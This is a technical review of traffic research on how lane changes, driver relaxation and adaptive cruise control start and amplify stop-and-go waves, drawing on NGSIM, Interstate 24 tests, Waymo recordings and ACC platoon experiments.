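| Driver | Speed during the slowdown (m/s) | Speed in the next ten seconds (m/s) |
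|---|---|---|
| Follows Newell's rule | 10 | 15 |
| Timid | 9 | 16 |
| Aggressive | 11 | 14 |

All three end up 50 metres behind where they would have been without the slowdown, but the driver behind the timid one has to respond to a deeper dip in speed. After five timid drivers in a row, the speed has fallen to 5 metres per second. An aggressive driver passes on a shallower but longer dip, and has less room to spare if another slowdown arrives before the spacing has recovered.

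In this simple case, an aggressive driver would cancel the effect of a timid one. Real drivers deviate by different amounts and at different times, so their effects may not fully cancel. Laval and Leclercq found that waves arose regardless of the details of the two behaviours. This makes the theory robust but harder to test, because researchers can infer little from a wave about which drivers produced it.

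### What makes a wave grow

Zheng and colleagues traced 53 oscillations, all of which began as local slowing and speeding up. Only 22 developed fully into waves that travelled on through the queue. Insertions accounted for this transition in 15 of the 22 cases (68%), and the other seven waves developed without one. A smaller share of all the oscillations, 53%, began with a lane change, but with only 22 fully developed cases the difference could easily be chance.

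Once under way, the waves had similar speeds, durations and amplitudes whether or not a lane change had started them, so an observer upstream could not tell from the wave itself what had triggered it.

Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis and simulation of the concave growth pattern of traffic oscillations*, compared nine oscillations from the leftmost lane of US 101 with those in the 25-car platoon in Hefei. In both, the variation in speed increased from car to car along the same flattening curve, which was about three-quarters as steep at the 25th car as at the start.

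Tian and colleagues concluded that lane changes do not affect how oscillations grow. Their comparison supports the weaker claim that oscillations can grow at this rate without lane changes. They chose oscillations whose first car drove as steadily as possible, left out vehicles that changed lanes, and used only the lane farthest from the ramps. They also shifted each set of measurements sideways until it lined up with the others, which hides differences in the size of the initial disturbance.

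Some of the platoon measurements fell slightly below the curve, and Tian and colleagues suggested that those drivers kept longer spacings because nobody could cut in. If so, the possibility of lane changes does affect growth, by making drivers follow more closely.

Ramps can change the size of a wave even if no driver overreacts. Ahn found that oscillations often shrank as they passed merges where the queue had filled the whole area, because inflow from the queued ramp offset the growth that lane changes caused. Suppose one in five vehicles leaving such a merge always comes from the ramp, and a wave makes the flow downstream swing between 1,500 and 1,125 vehicles per hour per lane. The flow on the freeway upstream then swings between 1,200 and 900. With the triangular relation used earlier, speeds swing between 30 and 15 mph downstream of the merge but only between 17 and 10 mph upstream,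 so the wave is smaller there even though traffic is slower.

An exit has the opposite effect. If one in five vehicles always leaves, a wave that swings between 17 and 10 mph downstream of the exit swings between 30 and 15 mph upstream. Schönhof and Helbing mention Daganzo's proposal that small oscillations grow through a "pumping effect" at ramps. A wave near an interchange can therefore grow for reasons that have little to do with short gaps or timid drivers.

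### Why similar lane changes have different effects

A lane change can also relieve a slowdown. Patire and Cassidy (2011), in *Lane changing patterns of bane and benefit*, studied a three-lane uphill expressway where slowdowns appeared periodically in the median and centre lanes. Early in the rush, drivers escaped the oncoming slowdowns by moving into the shoulder lane, which still had room, and those who stayed in the other two lanes had to brake only briefly.

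Later in the rush, the shoulder lane filled up and the same response became harmful because drivers who moved over forced others to brake. The slowdown spread across the lanes, and a lasting queue formed in all three. Patire reports in *Observations of lane changing patterns on an uphill expressway* that the outflow fell by 4 to 11% each day once the queue covered the foot of the hill. Detector records from many days show the main pattern, but the detailed vehicle paths come from eleven cameras on a single day.

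At this site, the slowdowns began before the lane changes, so lane changes were not the original cause. They did help turn brief slowdowns into lasting congestion. A study that only counted lane changes near a slowdown would not show which came first.

The direction of a lane change can also matter. *Microscopic features of the effect of vehicle overacceleration on traffic flow* (2025) followed individual cars in a simulation of two congested lanes that were returning to free traffic. A car that moved from the left lane to the right interrupted the recovery in the right lane and started one in the left. A later move from right to left gave the right lane room to recover again, without interrupting the recovery in the left.

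These simulations build on Boris Kerner's theory of how free traffic breaks down. According to Kerner, two tendencies compete when traffic meets a slower vehicle: drivers who cannot pass slow to its speed, which spreads the slowdown, while drivers who can overtake it speed up again and keep traffic flowing freely. In this account, lane changing mostly helps until the road becomes too crowded for it.

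In *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow*, Kerner, Koller and colleagues (2015) searched detector records from German freeways between 1996 and 2014 for the disturbances that set off breakdowns. In free traffic, clusters with a higher share of trucks are slightly slower and move downstream at the trucks' speed of 85 to 88 km/h. Traffic is also permanently a little slower near busy ramps. In most cases, congestion began when a truck cluster reached one of the slow areas near ramps.

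Similar clusters had passed the same ramps earlier without any effect, and none caused a breakdown between bottlenecks. The chance of a breakdown rose with the flow. For one on-ramp on the three-lane A5, Kerner and colleagues fitted the curve

probability = 1 / (1 + exp((6,800 − flow) / 456))

The probability is about 15% when the total flow across all three lanes is 6,000 vehicles per hour, 50% at 6,800 and 82% at 7,500. These figures are probably too high for an ordinary day, because the data came only from days when traffic broke down.

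Kerner's evidence shows how an ordinary disturbance can have a large effect when traffic is close to its limit, and Orosz and colleagues' simulations had a similar threshold. But Kerner's evidence concerns the start of congestion in free traffic, so it doesn't show what starts waves inside an existing queue.

Wilson (2008), in *Mechanisms for spatio-temporal pattern formation in highway traffic models*, argued that such a threshold could help reconcile researchers who regard instability as central to stop-and-go waves with those who do not. Wilson treated a lane change as an outside disturbance to a single lane, then asked whether that lane was stable. In traffic that is stable against small disturbances but not large ones, a lane change could supply the large disturbance and following behaviour could turn it into a wave. The wave would then need both, so it would make little sense to ask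 which of them caused it.

### Finding where a wave began

The NGSIM recordings cover only a small part of most waves. The US 101 section is 640 metres long, and the cameras recorded it for 45 minutes. Schönhof and Helbing give typical distances of 2.5 to 5 km between waves and periods of 4 to 20 minutes. At 15 mph, a wave crosses 640 metres in about 95 seconds and passes about 60 cars in each lane. If the wave started downstream of this section, the recording does not include its origin.

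Even a wave that appears to start on camera may have begun earlier. Suppose a driver's speed varies by 0.5 metres per second, the variation grows by 5% from car to car, and researchers can recognise a slowdown only when it reaches 2 metres per second. The variation reaches that size after about 28 cars, when the disturbance is 45 seconds old and has moved 300 metres upstream, almost half the length of the US 101 section. Researchers who look for the cause near the first vehicle that visibly slows will then miss it, and might wrongly blame a lane change just in front of that vehicle.

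Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a wave to following behaviour when a lane change started it. A driver who tolerates a short spacing behind a car that has just changed lanes may slow so gently that the first visible braking happens several cars further back, where nobody has changed lanes.

Errors in the vehicle positions also make it harder to tell whether a lane change or braking came first. NGSIM gives each position every tenth of a second, so an error of 0.3 metres in the distance between consecutive positions looks like a speed change of 3 metres per second. Smoothing removes most of this noise, but it also blurs the moment when a driver starts to brake. The lane change and the braking may be only a second or two apart, so a small timing error can reverse their apparent order.

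Several studies use the same recordings. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) describes the waves in the innermost lane of US 101 as forming mostly within the lane, though lane changes may trigger them. This agrees with the low share of waves that Zheng and colleagues attributed to lane changes on that road. The share was much higher on Interstate 80, so the US 101 result can't be assumed to hold on other roads.

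Wilson expected new data to settle the dispute within a few years. Sixteen years later, Ji and colleagues judged that the available data were still insufficient to describe statistically how waves begin. Their recordings from Interstate 24 are far larger than NGSIM. Using a 15 mph threshold, they identified 443 separate waves in the innermost lane over six days and 699 in the outermost lane, where the wave fronts covered less distance in total. They suggested that ramps might explain the shorter distances.

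The larger number of waves near the ramps could mean that merging drivers started many of them. But merging also makes the outer lane denser, and a long wave counts as several if the speed in part of it briefly rises above 15 mph. Ji and colleagues' method cannot separate these explanations because it traces waves by replacing the recorded vehicles with virtual ones, which are calculated from average speeds in each lane and never change lanes.

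## How automated vehicles change lanes on real roads

Human drivers change lanes in many ways, but an automated vehicle makes nearly the same movement each time. If its software accepts short gaps, every vehicle running that software will probably accept them in similar traffic.

### A week of tests on Interstate 24

In the fall of 2024, researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University spent a week driving six cars up and down a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, in ordinary traffic. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. All six cars had level 2 systems, which require constant human supervision. Each car carried a safety driver and at least one passenger who took notes, and instruments recorded its path.

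In five of the cars, labelled A to E, the system could change lanes at the driver's request. Car D could also suggest a lane change and make it once the driver agreed, and car E could start one without asking. The sixth car's lane-change feature did not work on this stretch of road, so its drivers changed lanes manually.

The team analysed 692 lane changes, some manual and some assisted. They kept only those in which the car moved at least 3 metres sideways in one continuous movement. This removed many double lane changes, but also some manual lane changes in which the driver moved over in steps while negotiating for space, so the manual sample leaves out some of the most difficult cases.

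### The sideways movement

In an assisted lane change, the sideways speed rose smoothly to a peak and fell again, following almost the same curve whatever the car's forward speed. Mattas and colleagues described the curve with this formula:

sideways speed = (peak speed / 2) × (1 + cos(π × time from the peak / width))

The width is the time the speed takes to rise before the peak, or to fall after it. The last column of the table is calculated from the curve.

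| Car | Peak sideways speed (m/s) | Rise (s) | Fall (s) | Greatest sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.77 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.91 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| D | 1.34 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.87 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.39 |

Four of the five systems moved sideways more gently than the human drivers and needed 7 seconds or more to change lanes. Car D finished in about 5 seconds, with a higher sideways speed and acceleration than most of the human drivers. (The fitted curves last a little longer than these times, probably because they include a very slow start.) Nobody who rode in car D complained that it felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Mattas and colleagues think its maker wanted the car to move as soon as it had room, before the traffic around it could change.

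Manual lane changes took longer on average than the ones drivers requested from the system. Human drivers usually reached higher sideways speeds, but they could still take longer because they moved over less evenly. Car E took longer to make some of the lane changes it started itself, and the team suggested that its developers may have wanted to give the driver time to notice.

The void ahead of the car and the spacing behind it depend on its forward speed and the gap it enters, so little can be inferred about them from its sideways movement.

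### The distance required by UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. It includes a critical distance to the vehicle behind in the target lane, measured when the system starts the lane change. With the values that Mattas and colleagues give, the formula is

critical distance = 1.4 × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3) + 1 × v

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes, and Δv is how much faster the rear vehicle is going. The first term is the distance the rear vehicle gains in the 1.4 seconds before its driver reacts. The second is what it gains while braking at 3 metres per second squared until the speeds match. The third is the one-second gap that remains between them.

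| Rear vehicle (m/s) | Lane changer (m/s) | Gained before braking (m) | Gained while braking (m) | One-second gap (m) | Critical distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 25 | 7 | 4.2 | 25 | 36.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 10 | 7 | 4.2 | 10 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 14 | 16.7 | 10 | 40.7 |

The rule therefore requires much more room when a car enters a faster lane slowly, which is also when it would open the largest void. But the formula is meant to prevent collisions, and a lane change that satisfies it can still slow the traffic behind. At 25 metres per second, the normal spacing from the earlier examples is 50.7 metres, or about 46 metres of clear road. If a car moves in 25 metres ahead of a new follower travelling at the same speed, it meets the rule but leaves that driver with 21 metres less clear road than normal. When the rear vehicle is faster,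 the formula even assumes that its driver will brake at 3 metres per second squared.

The regulation does not apply in the United States, so none of the tested cars had to comply. Mattas and colleagues checked 161 lane changes against it, all with another of their test cars less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Only cars A, B and C made enough of these lane changes for their systems to be assessed. All three systems sometimes started a lane change with the car behind closer than the critical distance, and so did the human drivers. Car C met the requirement most often.

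The older UN Regulation 79 defines a similar critical distance, and regulators approved most of the assisted lane-change systems on the European market under that regulation. A European version of one of these cars might therefore reject gaps that the American version accepts, but the study did not test any European versions.

### How the drivers behind reacted

Mattas and colleagues also recorded how hard the driver behind braked. They classed deceleration of up to 0.5 metres per second squared as no substantial braking, from there up to 3 as calm braking, and above 3 as hard braking. All three systems made lane changes that caused the driver behind to slow down. Car C did so least often, and only one assisted lane change, by car A, led to hard braking.

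In that case, the people in the cars said at the time that the situation was unsafe, and a simulation of an attentive driver's reactions also put it in the most difficult category. The researchers did not try to reproduce it, because they were working in live traffic. They argued that the system is so consistent that similar lane changes probably happen to its owners too. This is plausible, but they measured consistency in the sideways movement, which is weak evidence about how consistently the system accepts or rejects a gap. The driver was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but Mattas and colleagues worry that drivers may come to rely on the system too much.

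Real drivers braked substantially less often than the simulation or the critical distance would suggest. The researchers attributed this to relaxation.

These results don't show how often assisted lane changes make other people brake in everyday use. In many of the 161 cases, the team placed a test car near the lane changer to restrict its space. The drivers behind were also part of the experiment, and the cars were in communication with one another, so these drivers may have expected the lane change and slowed earlier and more gently than a stranger would have.

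Mattas and colleagues inferred from earlier research on lane changes and string instability that even calm braking could start a wave in dense traffic. They did not measure whether any slowdown travelled upstream or grew. The cameras along this stretch of Interstate 24 could help answer that question, because they record the ordinary traffic behind a lane changer as well as the test cars.

### Cars designed to drive without supervision

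Waymo, a robotaxi operator, has published recordings from its level 4 cars. Each car's sensors also record the vehicles around it, so researchers can compare automated and human lane changes in the same data. *Investigating autonomous vehicle discretionary lane-changing execution behaviour* (Ali, Sharma and Chen, 2024) makes this comparison for discretionary lane changes on city streets, using recordings from 2019. It also includes a larger sample of human lane changes that the NGSIM project filmed on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles in 2005.

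| | Waymo cars | Human drivers near Waymo cars | Human drivers, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 147 | 151 | 1,263 |
| Average duration (s) | 7.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Duration that 10% fell below (s) | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Average gap behind (m) | 15.2 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Average gap ahead (m) | 15.3 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| Variation in acceleration (m/s²) | 0.20 | 1.13 | 2.05 |

The Waymo cars took longer to change lanes than the human drivers, rarely changed lanes very quickly and kept a much steadier acceleration. Ali and colleagues also concluded that the Waymo cars kept larger gaps ahead and behind, but their figures only partly support this. The difference in the gap behind was not statistically significant, and the gap ahead was smaller than for the human drivers in the same recordings.

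Some of the published figures also cannot be right. The Waymo cars' gap ahead has a standard deviation of 76 metres, although the longest gap listed is 66 metres. Their average spacing is 2.5 metres, below the listed minimum of 7.8. The Waymo cars averaged 13.0 metres per second and the humans around them 4.5, which suggests either another error or that the two groups drove in very different traffic. The result for duration seems more reliable, because the average and the fastest lane changes differ between the groups in the same direction.

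The Waymo cars took 7.6 seconds to change lanes, about as long as the four gentler systems on Interstate 24. Humans took longer than the assisted systems on Interstate 24 but less time than the automated cars in the Waymo recordings. Mattas and colleagues used safety drivers on a freeway and Ali and colleagues used ordinary drivers on city streets, so it would be unwise to conclude that automated lane changes are generally slower than human ones.

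The Waymo recordings contain very little heavy congestion, where short gaps matter most, so Ali and colleagues could not tell whether the cars would accept smaller gaps there or move more abruptly. They suspected that a longer lane change would disturb both lanes more, but did not measure the effect on traffic.

A smooth lane change can still create a risk for the driver behind. Sharma, He and Chen (2026), in *Introducing the Transitional Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Changing Dataset*, summarise a follow-up that Ali published in 2025. It found a higher risk of rear-end collisions when the lane changer was automated than when it was human. The risk measure was the deceleration that the new follower would need to avoid a crash, which in its usual form is

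required deceleration = (speed difference)² / (2 × clear distance)

A driver who is 15 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster needs to brake at about 0.8 metres per second squared. A driver who is 10 metres per second faster needs to brake at about 3.3. The calculation does not include how smoothly the lane changer moves, so a car that moves over gently but enters slowly can score worse than one that moves over sharply at the speed of the lane. The measure describes how close a situation is to a collision and does not count crashes.

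### Cooperative and uncooperative behaviour

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examines the lane changer and the new follower in 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's recordings. A Waymo car changed lanes in 533 of them and was the new follower in 1,706. The other 5,397 involved only human drivers.

A clustering algorithm sorted the lane changers into two groups by behaviour, and did the same for the new followers. The researchers then labelled one group in each role cooperative and the other defective, meaning uncooperative. Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds on average to change lanes, compared with 3.6 for uncooperative ones, and moved sideways more slowly. They gained no speed from the lane change, while the uncooperative ones gained 1.4 metres per second. Cooperative new followers slowed by 5.0 metres per second, while uncooperative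 ones sped up by 1.5.

By these definitions, Waymo cars were cooperative more often than humans, both when changing lanes (69% against 58%) and as new followers (33% against 26%). Chung and colleagues acknowledged that the labels are open to interpretation. A new follower who slows by 5 metres per second may start a deceleration wave in the traffic further back, even if the driver is being cooperative.

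In their counts, human drivers slowed in 32% of cases after a Waymo car moved in ahead of them and in 25% after another human driver did. This fits the higher rear-end risk in Ali's follow-up. But the data come mostly from city streets, where some drivers may have been slowing for a red light or a queue.

Chung and colleagues then asked how often a lane change is a social dilemma, in which both drivers would do well by cooperating but at least one has a reason not to. Four payoffs decide this for each driver:

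- R is the payoff if both cooperate.
- P is the payoff if neither does.
- T is the payoff for not cooperating with a driver who does.
- S is the payoff for cooperating with a driver who does not.

In a social dilemma, R is greater than both P and S, and 2R is greater than T + S. The driver must also be tempted to take advantage of the other (T > R), afraid of being taken advantage of (P > S), or both. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if both apply, a stag hunt if only fear does, and a game of chicken if only temptation does.

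The researchers could not observe payoffs directly, so they used eleven measurements from before each lane change, such as speeds and gaps, to estimate the payoffs that best explained what the drivers did next. They assumed that drivers usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher payoff.

About 4% of the lane changes were social dilemmas for the lane changer and 11% for the new follower, mostly stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. Both drivers faced one at the same time in only 33 of the 7,636 cases, and in all 33 both drivers were human. These shares are rough because the model was only moderately good at predicting what a given pair of drivers would do. The model also has no payoffs for drivers further back, so the shares don't reflect the delay that a lane change can cause them even when it suits both drivers.

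In a simulation of repeated lane changes, cooperation increased whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. Each vehicle compared its results with those of a neighbour of the same type and tended to copy the neighbour if it had done better. Real drivers rarely learn how well another driver's lane change turned out, and a robotaxi's behaviour changes mainly when its developers change the software. The recordings also contained no lane changes between two automated cars, so the researchers had to assume that such cars would treat each other as they treat human drivers.

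### Doubts about the Waymo recordings

Chung and colleagues presented their work mainly as a method because they had doubts about the accuracy of the data. All three also worked on *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which compared Waymo's recordings with independent video of robotaxis driving in and around Phoenix without a safety driver. The team filmed these cars from a helicopter in January 2023 and measured the errors in its own video.

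According to the study, three features of the Waymo dataset could mislead researchers. Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, so it often omits what led up to a lane change or what followed. The driving dates from before 2021, and the software has changed considerably since. Waymo also smooths each vehicle's path using measurements from before and after each moment, which can hide sudden braking or small sideways corrections.

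Zhang and colleagues compared 13 robotaxi lane changes from Phoenix with 200 from the Waymo dataset. For the six seconds around each line crossing, they tracked the car's movement, its distances to the cars ahead and behind, and its speed relative to them. They calculated how much each pair of lane changes differed, allowing for differences in timing and for errors in the helicopter video. The Phoenix lane changes differed more from those in the Waymo dataset than those in the dataset differed from one another.

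The team estimated a 0.9% probability of getting such a result by chance. This is probably too low, because their test treated 2,600 comparisons as independent when all involved the same 13 Phoenix lane changes. The evidence was stronger for cars braking to a stop, with 38 cases from Phoenix. The dataset contained too few short gaps and too little sharp braking.

Smoothing could explain this, but so could newer software or the different streets, and Zhang and colleagues did not claim to separate these causes. Human drivers are a partial check because they don't receive software updates. In the Waymo dataset, the second car in a queue crossed the line at a green light 2.9 seconds after the first, compared with 2.3 seconds in an earlier study of three American intersections. That suggests a problem with the data or an unusual mix of streets, but the human drivers in Phoenix did not differ significantly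 from those in the dataset.

If smoothing is the reason, Waymo's cars may have driven less gently in 2019 than they appear to in the recordings. If newer software is the reason, the recordings may have been accurate but are now out of date. Either way, the averages from Ali and colleagues are a poor guide to how current robotaxis change lanes in dense traffic.

Another source is the Third Generation Simulation dataset (TGSIM), a successor to NGSIM that includes cars at automation levels 1, 2 and 3. Researchers filmed them from helicopters and overpasses, on freeways and at city intersections. Mattas and colleagues cite TGSIM as evidence that human drivers may behave differently around automated vehicles. In March 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that detailed analysis of its vehicle paths was still under way.

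### Driving-style settings and the choice of gap

Some cars let their owners choose how assertively the software drives. The supervised system that Sharma and colleagues tested offered three styles. Chill is more relaxed and minimizes lane changes, Hurry drives with more urgency, and Standard is between the two.

On a road in Apex, North Carolina, the team tested how a car in Hurry mode chooses a gap. A human driver positioned it in a lane that was about to become right-turn only, next to three cars travelling at about 40 mph in the target lane, and then handed control to the software. The car moved in between the first and second cars in 51 of 72 trials, behind the second car in 10, and ahead of all three in 11. When it started well back and about 5 mph slower than the first car, it sometimes rejected the nearest gap and waited for the next one.

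The first and second cars were 36.9 metres apart on average, close to the normal spacing of 39 metres that the earlier values give at this speed. The software therefore entered ordinary gaps in a moving lane, as human drivers do. A car that moved into the middle of such a gap would leave about 13 metres of clear road behind it, whereas UN Regulation 171 would require about 18 metres at equal speeds.

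The software varied how it prepared for lane changes. In one trial, the car slowed first and then matched the speed of the target lane, and the new follower slowed by 1.5 metres per second. In another, the car started further back and sped up first, and the new follower slowed by 2.3 metres per second. Two examples out of 72 do not show which approach generally disturbs traffic less.

All 72 trials used Hurry, so they cannot show whether the car would have chosen differently in Chill. The team used both styles in a further 80 trials designed to test the cars behind, and left open whether the setting affects how a car merges. A comparison would also have to separate the effect of driving style from that of speed, because in those 80 trials the car could exceed the speed limit by 40% in Hurry but by only 20% in Chill.

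## How automated vehicles respond to a cut-in and pass it on

After a car moves into a short gap, a human driver behind it usually tolerates the short spacing and lengthens it gradually, typically over 20 to 30 seconds according to Zhou and colleagues. Most adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems aim for a fixed time gap, so they start correcting as soon as a cut-in makes the gap too short. How sharply the car behind slows can therefore depend on whether a person or software controls its speed.

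### Why a fixed time gap can cause sudden braking

Manufacturers' ACC software is generally secret, so Zhou and Laval (2021), in *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied Openpilot, an open-source alternative that works through a production car's own ACC hardware. It calculates a target speed as follows:

target speed = leader's speed + k × (gap − desired gap)

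desired gap = T × leader's speed + standstill gap

T is the time-gap setting, and k determines how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap. When the radar detects a car moving in, Openpilot calculates a target speed for each of the two possible leaders and uses the lower one.

Suppose a lane is moving at 15 metres per second and a car enters at the same speed, leaving its new follower with a gap 12 metres too short. With the values from Zhou and Laval's simulations (T = 1.5 seconds and k = 1.33 per second), the follower's target speed is 15 − 1.33 × 12, which is below zero. The follower therefore brakes as hard as its settings allow, at slightly more than 2 metres per second squared, and slows to about 9 metres per second in 2.7 seconds.

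The follower then regains speed at only about 1 metre per second squared and keeps falling behind as it does so. By the time it is back at 15 metres per second, it has lost about 25 metres, twice as much as it needed to. If the lane is already moving at the ACC's set speed, the follower cannot catch up, and the extra distance remains as a void.

Zhou and Laval recorded harsh braking on the road when a car cut in less than 10 metres ahead of one running Openpilot. They suspected that manufacturers' systems behave similarly, because those systems use the same hardware and many owners report abrupt braking after cut-ins. But they did not have access to the manufacturers' software.

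### Adding relaxation to ACC

Zhou and Laval proposed letting the desired time gap start at a low value after a cut-in and rise gradually:

desired time gap = the larger of the initial time gap and 0.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) × (seconds since the cut-in / 20)

The rule sets a minimum time gap of 0.5 seconds, which rises to the normal 1.5 seconds over 20 seconds. In Cohen's earlier model of human relaxation, the rate at which the time gap rises depends on its starting value, but here the rate is always the same.

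In the example, the new follower starts with a time gap of 0.7 seconds. It waits 4 seconds, then lengthens the time gap by 0.05 seconds every second. At this speed, the car drops back 0.75 metres per second, so it travels at about 14.25 metres per second for 16 seconds. The driver behind it has to respond to a dip in speed of less than 1 metre per second instead of nearly 6.

Zhou and Laval tested the rule on open roads in a 2019 Honda Civic. In the cut-in test, the new gap was already close to the normal one, so relaxation made little difference and the target speed still dropped sharply. In another test, the Civic changed lanes close behind a faster car and kept nearly the same speed, but the faster leader also reduced the need to brake. These tests show that the rule runs on a production car, but they do not measure how much it reduces disruption.

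The evidence that relaxation helps comes from simulations. In a single lane, relaxation reduced the speed drop for both the lane changer and the cars behind and left shorter final gaps, although the cars took longer to return to normal. Zhou and Laval then simulated four lanes with a free speed of 35 metres per second and one car in the rightmost lane travelling at 30. Drivers moved left to pass it, which slowed the next lane and made some drivers there move left too. Over 100 runs, relaxation reduced the number of lane changes, raised average speed and shortened the permanent voids.

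All the simulated cars used ACC, and their settings put them at the limit of string stability. If the cars behind amplify disturbances, a smaller initial dip could matter more than it did in these simulations. Zhou and Laval acknowledged that their lane-changing model needs more work. Relaxation keeps cars close together for several seconds, so it depends on the cars being able to brake hard enough. In their safety test, Zhou and Laval raised the braking limit to handle an initial spacing of less than 10 metres.

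### Road tests of commercial ACC

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of production systems, reported in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* They drove seven different 2018 car models from two makes for more than 1,200 miles, each behind a car that followed set speed patterns. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and calculated whether a line of such cars would be string stable. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

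To test this result, seven identical cars followed a lead car in a line, with ACC set to its shortest following gap. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each follower slowed more than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, so its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. By then the 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop, so it underestimated the instability.

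Growth rates varied widely in simulations with the other fitted models. Most systems amplified the dip more slowly at the longest setting, but for one compact SUV the setting made almost no difference. The team did not test human drivers, so the results cannot show whether ACC is worse than human driving. Ordinary traffic also rarely has seven identical cars in a row on the same setting.

No vehicle cut in during these tests, but the fitted models give a rough estimate of the response. When the gap is suddenly 12 metres too short, the models for the shortest setting slow the car by only 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second, much less than in the Openpilot calculation. Real ACC may therefore respond to a cut-in almost as gently as a human driver. *Unveiling Traffic Wave of Linear Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this type of model closely fits many production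 systems. But Gunter and colleagues fitted their models to small speed changes by a leader that was already there, and a car may follow different rules when another vehicle suddenly appears close ahead.

A gentle first response can also grow into a larger slowdown further back. The model of the car used in the platoon slows by about 1.2 metres per second after this cut-in. If that drop in speed grew by 23% per car, it would reach 5 metres per second at the seventh car behind the new follower.

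Later experiments mostly support the finding of instability. Korbmacher and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, including these:

- At a Swedish test track, five ACC cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react, and were string unstable.
- In Hungary, tests of ten cars with ACC also found string instability.
- Seven cars with ACC and lane centring travelled almost 500 km together on public roads. Other drivers' lane changes made it hard to keep the group together, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

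The evidence on the time-gap setting is less consistent. In an open collection of several experiments, ACC appears unstable at short settings and more stable at long ones, whereas Gunter and colleagues found instability at both. Both results fit the theory, in which a longer time gap helps but may not be enough. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a simple controller that responds only to spacing and its own speed is stable only if the time gap is at least twice the time the car takes to adapt its speed. The international ACC standard has time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Even at 2.2 seconds, such a car would have to adapt its speed within 1.1 seconds, which would make the ride less comfortable.

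In some early simulations, congestion almost disappeared when a fifth of cars had ACC. The simulated controllers suppressed disturbances, which the tested production systems did not do. Cooperative ACC, in which cars also exchange data by radio, has done better. In one comparison of four cars, the cooperative system was string stable and ordinary ACC was not. However, it requires cars that can communicate, and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that these will be widespread soon.

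### Automated cars in mixed traffic

In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) examined how the share and order of automated cars affect traffic. They used about 10.6 million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, covering all four combinations of automated and human-driven leaders and followers. They fitted the same car-following model to each recording, then used the results to generate realistic settings for simulated vehicles at three speeds.

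The automated followers kept longer time gaps than the human ones at 10 metres per second, but shorter ones at 20 and 30. Fully automated traffic therefore had a lower flow than human traffic at the lowest speed and a higher flow at the other two. At 10 metres per second, mixed traffic could have an even lower flow than fully automated traffic, because automated cars kept particularly long gaps behind human drivers.

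Lyu and colleagues then calculated how slow variations in speed would change along a line of 100 vehicles. The table gives the share of followers that amplified a disturbance at all, the total growth and the periods at which growth typically occurred.

| Speed (m/s) | Followers that amplify | Growth over 100 vehicles, worst mixes | Periods that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57–67% | up to about 3.5 times | about 1 minute or longer |
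| 20 | 27–53% | up to about 1.4 times | about 10 minutes or longer |
| 30 | 14–24% | less than about 1.05 times | about 26 minutes or longer |

The growth figures are 95th percentiles, so about one in twenty simulated lines with the same mix had stronger growth. Automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify disturbances at 20 and 30 metres per second, while both types often amplified them at 10 metres per second.

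The order of the vehicles matters as well as their number. Lyu and colleagues described it with a clustering value, where 0 means random order and 1 means complete separation of the two types:

probability that an automated car follows another = share + clustering × (1 − share)

If half the cars are automated, the probability that an automated car follows another automated car is 50% in random order and 80% with a clustering value of 0.6. Disturbances grew most when automated cars were both numerous and clustered, because each car could further amplify a disturbance already amplified by the one ahead. Alternating automated and human-driven cars partly interrupted this growth. Clustering also raised flow at the higher speeds, so a dedicated lane for automated cars could carry more traffic but be less stable.

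On a simulated ring road, adding more automated cars raised the maximum flow when the vehicles used settings from the higher speeds. Once the ring became too dense, however, flow fell more steeply and waves of slow traffic kept travelling upstream. In congestion, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of the mixtures shown, whichever speed the settings came from. The vehicles kept the same settings even after slowing down, although the study found that following behaviour changes with speed.

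Growth of 3.5 times over 100 vehicles is only about 1.3% per follower, far below the 23% in Gunter and colleagues' platoon. That platoon had identical cars at the shortest setting, whereas Lyu and colleagues mixed many systems and drivers. The fitting method may also matter. Lyu and colleagues chose the settings that best reproduced the next two seconds of driving, which is weak evidence of how a car responds to a disturbance that repeats every ten minutes.

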